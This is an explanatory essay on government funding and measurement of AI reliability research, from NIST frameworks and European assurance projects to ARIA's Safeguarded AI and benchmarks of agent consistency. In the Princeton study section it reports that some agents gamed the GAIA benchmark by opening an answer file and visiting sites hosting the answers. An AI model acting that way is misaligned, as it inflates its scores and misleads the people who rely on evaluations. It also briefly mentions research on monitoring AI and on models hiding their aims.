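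The second, the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society, was one of the seven from 2023. The University of Maryland leads it, and NIST helped fund it. It mainly aims to give the public, especially groups that AI has served badly, a say in how people design and govern these systems. That could improve reliability indirectly, since users are often the first to know what counts as a failure. But most of its work would not fit the engineers' definition, so counting its full $20 million as reliability research would considerably overstate spending in that field.

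### NIST and the business of measurement

NIST funds much less research than NSF, but it has greatly influenced what people mean by trustworthy AI. Congress ordered it to write a framework for managing AI risk, and NIST published the first version in January 2023. The framework is voluntary for companies and organises the work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (describe the system's purpose and setting), measure, and manage (act on what the measurements show).

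The first of the framework's seven traits of a trustworthy system is "valid and reliable", which NIST treats as the base for the other six. A system is valid if there is objective evidence that it meets the requirements of a particular use. Under the "measure" function, organisations should demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, and document how far their results apply outside the conditions in which they developed it.

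That is sensible advice, but NIST does not set a failure rate or prescribe a number of tests. It couldn't easily do so in one document meant for hospitals, banks and video games. Two companies can both follow the framework while one runs 100 tests and the other runs 100,000. Unlike AGREE's 1957 report, NIST's framework leaves both the target and the test to the user. In July 2024, NIST published a supplement on generative AI that lists twelve risks, including confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests actions for each.

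NIST's older work on measurement is closer to what AGREE did. Since 1992 it has run the Text Retrieval Conference, in which more than 250 groups have tested search methods on shared collections of documents. NIST began testing face recognition in 1993. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the companies have never seen, so they can't tune their products to the test.

In 2019 NIST reported on its tests of 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers. Many of the algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to mistake two different people for the same person in some demographic groups than in others. An algorithm with an excellent overall score could therefore be unreliable for a large part of the population.

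In May 2024 NIST began a programme called ARIA to test AI applications by checking the model's answers, having people try to make it misbehave, and watching ordinary users work with it. The last method comes closest to measuring reliability, because the inputs come from real users instead of a test designer. NIST had also set up the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), a consortium attached to the institute had more than 200 members, who were to help develop ways of measuring AI safety.

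### Why there is no official total

The government publishes its AI research spending every year but does not say how much goes to reliability. The progress report describes two categories, "Core AI" for projects mainly about AI and "AI Crosscut" for projects that involve AI but that agencies report under another heading. Neither category includes classified spending or divides the rest by purpose, so a grant for making a model more powerful cannot be told apart from one for finding out how often it fails.

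The report also has a table that marks with an X which of the 2023 plan's nine priorities each of 21 agencies and departments works on. Eleven of the 21 have an X for the safety and security of AI systems. An X means "some level of effort", which could be one employee or a programme worth tens of millions of dollars.

Programmes that aren't about AI can also fund relevant work. One of NSF's largest, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, pays mainly for cybersecurity research, but the National Science and Technology Council notes that it also supports projects on detecting deepfakes and reducing hallucination in AI systems. Counting the whole programme would greatly exaggerate spending on reliability, but leaving it out would miss research on hallucination, one of the most common ways language models fail.

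More detailed accounts would not settle every case, because the topics overlap. A face recognition system that makes 100 times as many false matches for one group as for another has a fairness problem, but it also has a reliability problem, because it fails far too often under ordinary conditions. Interpretability is also hard to classify, because it may or may not help anyone predict a failure. Privacy, the fastest-growing topic in the NSF sample, is easier to separate from reliability, because a system can protect personal data perfectly and still give wrong answers.

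The available estimates for NSF therefore depend heavily on what they count:

| What the estimate counts | Amount per year | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10 million planned | NSF's call for proposals | Includes philanthropic money; ran for only two years |
| Programmes focused on trustworthy AI | About $20 million | Federation of American Scientists' figure for dedicated programmes | Misses ordinary grants |
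| Grants mainly on robustness and safety | About $48 million | 6% of NSF's nearly $800 million for AI research | Includes defence against attacks |
| Grants mainly on any of the four trust topics | $80–120 million | 10–15% of the same sum | Includes fairness and privacy |
| Grants at least partly on those topics | About $144 million | 18% of the same sum | Counts the whole of each grant |

The last three amounts apply the computing directorate's shares to all of NSF's AI spending, so they would be wrong if the other directorates have different priorities. For research on whether AI systems work dependably, $48 million is the most reasonable of the five estimates, though the true figure could easily be $30 million or $70 million because the sample is small. By comparison, DARPA budgeted $36.3 million in fiscal year 2019 for just two defence programmes, Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy.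 That is close to what NSF, the country's main civilian funder of computer science, probably spent on the subject in a typical year.

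## 2019 to 2026: Programmes in Britain, continental Europe and Asia

Britain, France and Germany each funded dependable AI through named programmes with their own budgets and end dates, so their spending is easier to trace than that of the American civilian agencies. Much of it concerned machines that need official approval, such as cars, trains and aircraft. Manufacturers must give the approving authority evidence that these machines are safe, but around 2019 there was no agreement on what form that evidence should take when a machine relied partly on a neural network.

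### Trustworthy Autonomous Systems

Britain's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme ran from 2020 to 2024. The national research funder, UKRI, gives its budget as £33 million in *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*. UKRI wanted autonomous systems to work as expected for their purpose and to fit their legal, ethical and social surroundings. The University of Southampton, which ran the programme's central hub with Nottingham and King's College London, describes the goal as systems that are "trustworthy in principle and trusted in practice". These are separate goals because people can trust a system that often fails.

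Six research groups worked alongside the hub on functionality, resilience, security, trust, verifiability and governance. UKRI also offered up to £3 million for up to four projects on responsibility. So only part of the £33 million went to reliability in the engineering sense.

In 2023, Sinem Getir Yaman, Ana Cavalcanti, Radu Calinescu and colleagues described one of the programme's more practical products, a language for specifying how a robot should behave around people. In one of their examples, a care robot must open the curtains within 60 seconds of a request. If the user is undressed, it must refuse, unless the user is very distressed, in which case it must still open them. Software translates such rules into mathematics and searches for conflicts. If another rule said that the curtains must always stay closed while the user is undressed, the robot would have no permitted action when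 an undressed user was very distressed, and the designers would find this out before anybody built the robot. This helps with defining failure, which is often the hardest part of a reliability claim, but it doesn't show that the robot can recognise distress.

The programme exhibited its results at a two-day event in London in March 2024. UKRI's *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026) covers the much larger fund that paid for TAS. Its evaluators used surveys, interviews and publication data, and reviewed 33 earlier reports on 22 of the fund's programmes. These methods can measure how much research took place and identify who valued it, but they cannot determine whether robots now fail less often.

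### Confiance.ai

France concentrated more on industry. ActuIA's *Confiance.ai* reports that the programme started in January 2021 with €45 million over four years, as part of a national effort to make AI-based systems secure, reliable and certifiable. The programme studied how engineers should specify, build, test and maintain critical products that contain machine learning. The partners spent the first year reviewing existing methods, then developed tools and tried them on industrial problems, such as Renault's inspection of welds.

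The French public research institute CEA-List (2021) reported that by October 2021 the programme had methods for evaluating robustness, describing datasets and attaching confidence intervals to predictions. The programme also helped pay for MAPIE, an open-source library that calculates such intervals using a technique called conformal prediction.

Suppose a network estimates a drone's distance from its landing pad. Engineers measure the network's error on $n$ test landings and sort the errors from smallest to largest. To cover the true distance with probability $1-\alpha$, they take the error at position

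$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and use it as a margin on either side of every later estimate. With 99 test landings and a target of 90%, $k$ is 90. If the 90th error is 0.4 metres, the margin is 0.4 metres. The method works because the error on the next landing is equally likely to fall at any of 100 positions in the ranking, and 90 of those are within the margin.

Conformal prediction requires no assumptions about how the network works, which is a great advantage, but it does assume that future landings resemble the test landings. The 90% is also an average, so it could consist of 98% in clear weather and 50% in fog. Like other reliability testing, conformal prediction needs many tests to support a low failure rate. A margin that fails only once in a million landings requires at least 999,999 test landings.

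IRT SystemX, the research institute that led the programme, announced the main deliverables in March 2024 in *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024): a method covering a system's whole life, a set of open-source tools, and plans for a foundation to maintain them. IRT SystemX's *Chapitre IA de confiance* (2025) counts nearly fifty partners and says that they tested the method on industrial cases. It adds that manufacturers need such methods to comply with European rules, including the AI Act. That gives companies a reason to use the tools, which many research programmes fail to provide. A better test of the €45 million would be how many products authorities approve based on the method.

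### Building a safety argument for a pedestrian detector

Germany's KI Absicherung ("AI assurance") project tried to build a complete safety argument for a single function in autonomous driving. It ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with a budget of €41 million, according to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*. The federal economics ministry paid €19.2 million of that, and Volkswagen led the 24 partners.

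Nagel (2022), in *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung*, reported on the part played by Valeo, a car-parts supplier. The partners wanted a chain of reasoning that experts would accept as grounds for using a neural network in a safety function. They didn't expect to remove the remaining risk, only to make it easier to estimate. Their main example was a network that finds pedestrians in camera images. An assurance case for such a detector takes roughly these steps:

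1. Engineers name the danger, which is that the car hits a pedestrian it could have avoided, and decide how much of that risk is acceptable.
2. They turn this into a contract for the detector. "Detect a pedestrian on the road" is too vague. The contract has to say who counts as a pedestrian, at what distance, and how much of the body a parked car may hide. It also lists assumptions, for example that the camera works and that another component compares the results with radar.
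3. They set a target. One proposal was that the detector should correctly find pedestrians with a confidence above, say, 70% on 95% of inputs, with the remaining errors spread evenly over different situations.
4. They list weaknesses that could break the contract. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (2020) gives the example of a network that reports a pedestrian of physically impossible size. One possible cause of such weaknesses is unbalanced training data.
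5. They add a safety mechanism for each weakness, such as a check on the size of detected people, and measure whether it works. If it doesn't, they combine it with others or try another.
6. They draw the argument as a tree. The claim that the detector fulfils its contract is at the top. Below it are narrower claims, for example that fog doesn't disable the detector and that the test data represents real streets. Test results and other evidence support the claims at the bottom.

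Valeo's report includes such trees for robustness to disturbances, for brittleness and for how well a dataset represents the conditions of use.

A safety argument laid out as a tree can look convincing and still have gaps. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021), from a Fraunhofer institute in Munich, examines one safety mechanism. A detector marks each pedestrian with a rectangular box. Researchers usually score the box by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. A box that is too small can get the same score as one that is too large. If the correct box is 100 pixels wide, a box of the same height that covers only 80 of those pixels scores 0.8, and so does one that is 125 pixels wide and covers all 100. The small box is much more dangerous when a car's software uses it to check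 whether there is room to pass.

Cheng and colleagues therefore tied the measure to the safety goal and added a cautious processing step after the detector. The simplest step of this kind is to enlarge every box. If a box of width $w$ overlaps the correct one with a score of at least $s$, the correct box can stick out sideways by at most

$$w\left(\frac{1}{s}-1\right)$$

For a score of 0.8, that is a quarter of the width. Extending the box by a quarter of its width on each side, and a quarter of its height at the top and bottom, guarantees that it covers the pedestrian.

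The guarantee holds only if the score was at least 0.8, and only tests can show how often that is true. Enlarging the boxes does not help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, because there is no box to enlarge. Large boxes can also make the car brake for people who are safely on the pavement.

When Cheng and colleagues translated their argument into statements for a theorem prover, they discovered that it needed further claims and mathematical concepts that they had left out. They also found limitations in the Dempster–Shafer rules, a method for combining uncertain evidence that Valeo's report applies to an argument about robustness. Under these rules, each piece of evidence divides its weight between "true", "false" and "don't know". If one test gives a claim 0.8 support and another gives it 0.7, with the rest on "don't know", the combined support is

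$$1 - (0.2 \times 0.3) = 0.94$$

This calculation requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent. If both tests used the same photographs, 0.94 is too high, for much the same reason that Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed together more often than expected. Somebody also has to choose the 0.8 and the 0.7, usually by judgement, so the result is not a measured probability, although it looks like one.

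### Where the evidence ran out

Supporting the top claim ultimately requires a failure rate. To show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million, testers would need about three million labelled pedestrians without a miss. Thirty successive video frames of the same person hardly count as thirty separate tests. KI Absicherung devoted a sub-project to computer-generated images, which can supply rare situations in any quantity, but engineers then need evidence that the network responds to artificial pedestrians as it does to real ones.

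Safety mechanisms such as better training data or a plausibility check probably reduce the number of missed pedestrians, but engineers often can't measure by how much, so this part of the argument stays qualitative. Even after the project ended, Burton and Herd wrote in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* that many regard demonstrating safety as one of the hardest obstacles to using machine learning in critical systems.

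The project's results went to the standards committees for automated driving, including the one behind ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, which was published in December 2024. That is an achievement for a research project, but the German government is now funding a successor. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a €34.5 million project, running from March 2025 to February 2028, that is meant to provide the basis for a uniform proof of safety and so help with regulatory approval. This goal suggests that KI Absicherung did not produce a proof that authorities accept.

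Rail engineers had the same problem. The German project safe.trAIn worked on driverless regional trains from January 2022 to March 2025, and Fraunhofer developed a safety case for it. A presentation from the project's last months still listed the lack of a rail safety standard for AI perception, and unclear requirements for assessing it, among the challenges (safe.trAIn, 2025).

### Safeguarded AI

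Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which resembles DARPA, tried to replace much of this argument with mathematical proof. Its programme began in mid-2024 and ends in 2027, with £59 million in funding according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described today's AI as brilliant in many ways but unreliable, which limits its use where safety matters.

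Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, set out the original plan as the programme's first director. He objected that ordinary evaluations try a finite set of questions, so a good result gives little confidence about the questions nobody asked. He wanted a limit on the probability of harm that holds for every starting condition in a defined set, such as all plausible states of an electricity grid. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe the three parts that such a guarantee needs:

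- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

Dalrymple's example of a specification compares the AI with doing nothing. Let $\omega$ stand for everything outside the AI's control, such as the weather, and let $H_v$ mean that person $v$ comes to harm. The requirement is

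$$P_\omega\bigl(\exists v:\ H_v(\text{AI},\omega)\ \text{and not}\ H_v(\text{nothing},\omega)\bigr) < 10^{-4}$$

The chance that the AI harms anyone who would otherwise have been fine must be less than 1 in 10,000. An AI that never acts meets this requirement, so Dalrymple also wanted a specification of success at the task.

A small example shows how a proof works. Suppose an AI controls the current through a transformer in the grid, and engineers want to keep the transformer at most 60°C warmer than the air around it. If $x$ is the temperature difference now, the world model gives the difference one minute later as

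$$x_{\text{next}} = 0.9x + u + w$$

The transformer loses a tenth of its excess heat, the AI's choice of current adds $u$ degrees, and everything the model leaves out adds $w$. The AI can choose any $u$ from 0 to 5, and the engineers assume that $w$ never exceeds 1. If $x$ is at most 60, then $x_{\text{next}}$ is at most

$$0.9 \times 60 + 5 + 1 = 60$$

A transformer that starts below the limit therefore stays below it for ever, whatever the AI does within its range.

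This inequality is a simple proof certificate, which is evidence that is easy to check even if it was hard to find. In Dalrymple's plan, powerful AI models would search for certificates, and a small, formally verified program would check them. Nobody would have to trust the AI models, but people would still have to audit the world model and the specification.

Real grids have thousands of interacting parts, and the programme needed a language that could describe all of them and the uncertainty about each. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of funded projects has 22 teams working on the theory behind such languages. They were meant to produce a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

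### Who verifies the world model?

The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds made the main objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argued that the approach moves the problem without solving it, because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. The proof about the transformer is flawless, but if the missing effects can add 2 degrees a minute instead of 1, the temperature difference can climb towards 70°C.

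Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the model's possible errors in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a controller proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$, the chance each minute that the transformer heats up more than the model allows, is one in a million. The guaranteed probability of staying safe then falls to 59% over the 525,600 minutes in a year. To keep the yearly risk below one in 10,000, $\varepsilon$ has to be below about one in five billion. Showing this by observation alone would take about 30,000 years without a single such failure of the model, or 30 years with a thousand transformers. The limits that Butler and Finelli found for testing software also apply to testing the world model.

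*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the programme's approach, arguing that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as reality stays within the range the model allows. For example, the engineers could assume that the missing effects add up to 3 degrees instead of 1. They would then have to limit the AI's heating to 3 degrees a minute instead of 5, because 54 + 3 + 3 is also 60. The guarantee would be easier to believe, but the transformer could carry less current.

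The defence also relies on monitoring. If the temperature rises faster than the model allows, the system hands control to a simpler backup. In one version, the verifier checks before each action that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards, so the proof only has to cover a short time. This weakens the 30,000-year calculation, because an error in the model causes harm only if the backup is too late.

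I find no flaw in that for transformers, whose physics is well known and which heat up slowly.

The answer is weaker for living things. Hatfield-Dodds cites a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans, which he thinks would need roughly a thousand years of progress in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour probably can't be both accurate and readable. They suggest allowing for a range of possible behaviour, but widening the range reduces what anyone can prove. They also reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least requires people to write them down. Writing assumptions down makes the wrong ones easier to find but doesn't correct them.

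### The programme changes course

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation to adapt leading AI models for this work, but cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen none of the applicants.

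ARIA also dropped the planned second round of applications to physical systems. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved the £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof. She also judged that a timely international agreement to use powerful AI only behind verified safeguards had become less likely.

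The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify critical software components, and others to attack them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. ARIA's new chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had started DARPA's HACMS programme, whose verified software withstood professional attackers.

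This choice makes the world-model problem much smaller, because a firewall deals mainly with data and program code, which people can describe exactly. AI can also do much of the labour that such proofs once required of people. But the research question has changed. ARIA originally wanted to show that an AI could run something like a grid better than existing methods, with a guaranteed limit on harm. A verified firewall would show that AI can help write reliable software, which is valuable, but it would not test the original claim.

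### The AI Security Institute's grants

The British government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models and pays outside researchers. In 2024 it announced £8.5 million for grants on "systemic" safety, meaning the effects of AI on institutions and services such as healthcare and finance. In 2025 it added a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on safeguards, control, alignment and society's resilience. Its largest fund, the Alignment Project, started in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced the first 60 projects. That total includes contributions from companies, charities and other public bodies.

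The three funds total about £40 million, and the Alignment Project accounts for two-thirds of it. Its topics include interpretability, methods for monitoring AI systems, and theoretical research on how a person could check the work of a more capable machine. Nearly all of this is reliability research in the broad sense, but very little is in the narrow sense. For example, research into whether a model hides its aims would not measure how often the model will misread a refund request. The institute has not published a separate figure for reliability, and the systemic grants are too varied to classify by title.

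### State research in China and Japan

China's national AI plan of 2017 called for AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". In Chinese policy documents, "controllable" often means that China controls the technology and doesn't depend on foreign suppliers, so a project on "controllable AI" may concern domestic chips rather than limits on what an AI system does.

In 2022 the National Natural Science Foundation of China issued the clearest official call for research on reliability, a major research plan on "explainable and generalisable" AI methods. The foundation named poor robustness, poor explainability and heavy dependence on data as the basic weaknesses of deep learning. It offered about 800,000 yuan for a small project and 3 million for a large one, but gave no total for the plan. In late 2023 it also invited proposals on generative AI, with the alignment of models' values and automatic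 evaluation among the topics. The results are scattered across ordinary scientific papers, which makes it hard to judge what the funding produced.

Japan separated basic research from industrial guidance. In 2020 the Japan Science and Technology Agency started the Core Technologies for Trusted Quality AI Systems programme, which supports university teams for about five and a half years each. One team, led by Isao Echizen at the National Institute of Informatics, built software that detects computer-generated faces, and a company later adopted it. The software helps people trust what they see online, but it doesn't make the AI systems they use more dependable.

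The industrial work is closer to reliability engineering. Japan's industrial technology agency, NEDO, paid the research institute AIST to develop a *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline*, first published in 2020 and revised several times since. The guideline starts with the quality users need, derives requirements for the machine-learning component, and lists properties of the data and model that developers can check.

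Two of those properties can conflict. Training data should cover every important situation, such as a pedestrian on a rainy night, and reflect how often each situation occurs. If one image in 1,000 shows a rainy night, a dataset of 10,000 images contains only ten. Adding 1,000 more improves coverage but makes rainy nights about a hundred times as common as they should be relative to other scenes. The overall error rate on that dataset then no longer predicts the error rate on the road. Under the guideline, developers should consider both properties and be more thorough where the risk is higher. NEDO paid for the guideline as part of a larger AI programme, and there is no published total for Japan's spending on the subject.

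### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government has also funded research directly, putting S$50 million into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022. The centre became the country's AI safety institute in 2024. Singapore's best-known contribution to the field, however, is a list of research problems.

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers and officials from the United States and China, met in Singapore to discuss what safety research the world needs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published the following month, divides this research into three areas. Assessment covers measuring what a system can do and how much harm it might cause. Development covers specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying the result. Control covers monitoring a system in use and intervening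 when something goes wrong.

For the refund agent, assessment would include measuring how often it pays the wrong amount, development would include training it to follow the shop's policy, and control would include stopping it when its payments look unusual. Reliability in the narrow sense appears in all three areas, mixed with alignment and security. The document doesn't rank the areas or give budgets for them, so a funder can't use it to decide how to divide limited money.

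The Consensus offers a way to decide which results rival countries and companies can share. Competing aircraft manufacturers exchange safety information because an accident involving one of them can put passengers off flying altogether. It argues that AI developers similarly share an interest in methods for assessing risk and verifying systems. Some safety research is harder to share, since a better way of making a model follow instructions can also make it a better product.

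## 2024 to 2026: Measuring the reliability of AI agents

Until 2024, most benchmarks gave an AI agent one attempt at each task and reported the average score. In June 2024 the software company Sierra released τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a customer-service simulation that repeats each task several times. The benchmark popularized all-of-$k$ success, the share of tasks an agent completes on all $k$ attempts.

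In each τ-bench task, a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online shop. The agent being tested has tools for reading and changing a customer database, and a written policy on matters such as refunds. After the conversation, software checks whether the database is in the correct state, so an agent that refunds the wrong order fails even if it was polite.

GPT-4o, then one of the best models, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% in all eight attempts. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks and attempts, it would have completed only about 2% ($0.61^8$) in all eight. It could therefore do some tasks dependably and many others only sometimes.

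Testers need some care to estimate all-of-k success from a limited number of attempts. Suppose an agent succeeds on $c$ of $n$ attempts at a task. τ-bench takes every possible group of $k$ attempts and counts the share in which all $k$ succeeded:

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of}\ \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With four successes in five attempts and $k = 2$, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate is 60%. Squaring the success rate would give 64%, but that method gives estimates that are too high on average, because a lucky run of attempts raises the square by more than an equally unlucky run lowers it.

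### Twelve metrics for one agent

All-of-k success measures only whether an agent finishes the job every time. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University published a much fuller set of measurements at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge their systems, and found four recurring concerns. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it still performs well when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can predict its own failures, and safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

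They divided these four dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The ranges below come from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an online dashboard of the results.

| Dimension | Metric | What it compares or counts | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure on repeated attempts | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | How often the agent uses each type of action | 0.77–0.90 |
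| Consistency | Order of actions | The sequence of actions | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without tool failures | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with and without changed data formats | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompts | Accuracy with original and reworded instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
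| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Confidence on successes and on failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence and outcome, task by task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | Severity of the violations that did occur | 0.39–0.88 |

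An agent can easily have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Discrimination measures whether successes get higher confidence than failures, and random guessing would score 0.5. If an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks and states 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers to check.

The outcome consistency score, $C_{\text{out}}$, is the average of $(2\hat p_t-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat p_t$ is the share of attempts on which the agent completes task $t$.

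Consistency is the average of the task scores. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. If an agent completes three tasks 5, 4 and 2 times out of 5, its accuracy is 11 out of 15, or 73%. The tasks score $1^2 = 1$, $0.6^2 = 0.36$ and $(-0.2)^2 = 0.04$, so its consistency is $1.40/3$, or 0.47.

Expanding the square shows how this relates to all-of-k success. If $A$ is the accuracy and $S$ is the average of $\hat p_t^2$, which approximates success on two attempts in a row, then

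$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - 4(A - S)$$

In the example, $A$ is 0.733 and $S$ is 0.600, which again gives 0.47. Outcome consistency therefore penalises the gap between succeeding once and succeeding twice, but it doesn't penalise an agent for failing every time. The least accurate agent on the dashboard completed 16.7% of tasks but scored 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents.

An earlier preprint of the study used the wrong formula for this metric. Princeton University explains that the formula used a variance estimate that was too large for the purpose, so every task with mixed results scored zero. With that formula, the three tasks above would have scored 0.33 instead of 0.47. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the ICML version corrects it.

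The corrected score has a smaller weakness. It describes only the attempts that took place, and a few attempts can make an agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that behaved like a coin toss would score 0.2 on average after five attempts, not 0. This bias shrinks with more attempts, so scores from studies that used different numbers of attempts aren't directly comparable.

### Fifteen models over two years

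Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used only the airline tasks from τ-bench, and kept 26 of the original 50 because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

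Each agent attempted each task five times. Wherever possible, the researchers set the models to pick the most probable next word instead of choosing partly at random. The answers still varied, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic can change with the load on the servers. The researchers then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, different date formats and field names, and simulated tool failures. The reworded instructions imitated the way people type, with typos and abbreviations such as "pls". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

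The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Newer models were noticeably better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency remained low. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' behaviour varies more because they can solve a problem in more ways.

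Rewording a request also still made some models less accurate. The agent with the lowest prompt robustness score, 0.76, lost about a quarter of its accuracy when the same request was reworded. The losses were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because an agent that slightly misreads an open-ended question can start a completely different search.

The discrimination results matter most to a shop that wants its refund agent to pass doubtful claims to a person. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating successes from failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. With any of the other models tested, the shop would be sending claims to its staff more or less at random. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

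Several of these findings are weaker than they look. Most agents scored close to 1 when faults were injected, which suggests that faults did little harm, but the agents encountered few errors. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but their published pseudocode shows that the software that created the fault also retried the call up to three times. The retries had a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of succeeding, so all three failed in $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$, or 10.5%, of cases. The agent therefore received an error on only about 2% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, it had about an 80% chance of seeing no error at all. High scores under those conditions are little evidence of how an agent would perform if the order database were down for an hour.

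The τ-bench results also come from only 26 tasks. For an agent with an 80% success rate, the standard error is about eight percentage points, so a ten-point lead over another agent could easily be luck. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, judged whether the agents broke rules, though it is weaker than many of them. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a model as the judge raises its own reliability concerns.

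They also kept safety out of the overall score, because averaging it with the other measures would hide the rare failures that do the most damage. They calculated safety by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. One agent broke a rule in about 6% of tasks and still scored 0.97.

The researchers found that some agents had been able to cheat on GAIA. The correct answers were in a file that the agent could open, folder names revealed which benchmark it was taking, and some agents went directly to websites that host the answers. An agent that looks up the answers is both accurate and consistent, so these leaks inflate reliability scores as well as capability scores. The researchers fixed all three problems for the final version.

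Their newsletter post on the preprint, *New Paper* (2026), called the findings tentative but suggested that unreliability might help explain why agents had changed the economy less than their benchmark scores led people to expect. That explanation is plausible for 2024 and 2025. In late November 2026, however, the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, none released after May, so it provides little evidence about the models companies now use.

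### Easy questions and long tasks

Google DeepMind and Google Cloud tested newer models on questions that people find easy. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions in families of four similar ones. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

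The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They got all four answers right in only 86% of families on average, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could get at least one answer right in every family, so their failures were lapses rather than missing abilities. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the exam, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

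Most of the drop from 97% to 86% would occur even if the agent's mistakes were scattered at random. An agent that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right $0.97^4$, or 89%, of the time. Raising its single-try score to 99.5% would raise the figure for four in a row to about 98%, with no separate work on consistency. The exam is good evidence that a small error rate matters when errors add up, but much weaker evidence that consistency is a different ability from accuracy.

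The 3% figure also isn't the rate at which these models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if, in May or June 2026, at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. This is a sensible way to build a hard test from easy questions, but it overrepresents the models' weak spots by design.

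The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the time people needed to the model's chance of success. A model's "50% horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its "80% horizon", the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is always shorter.

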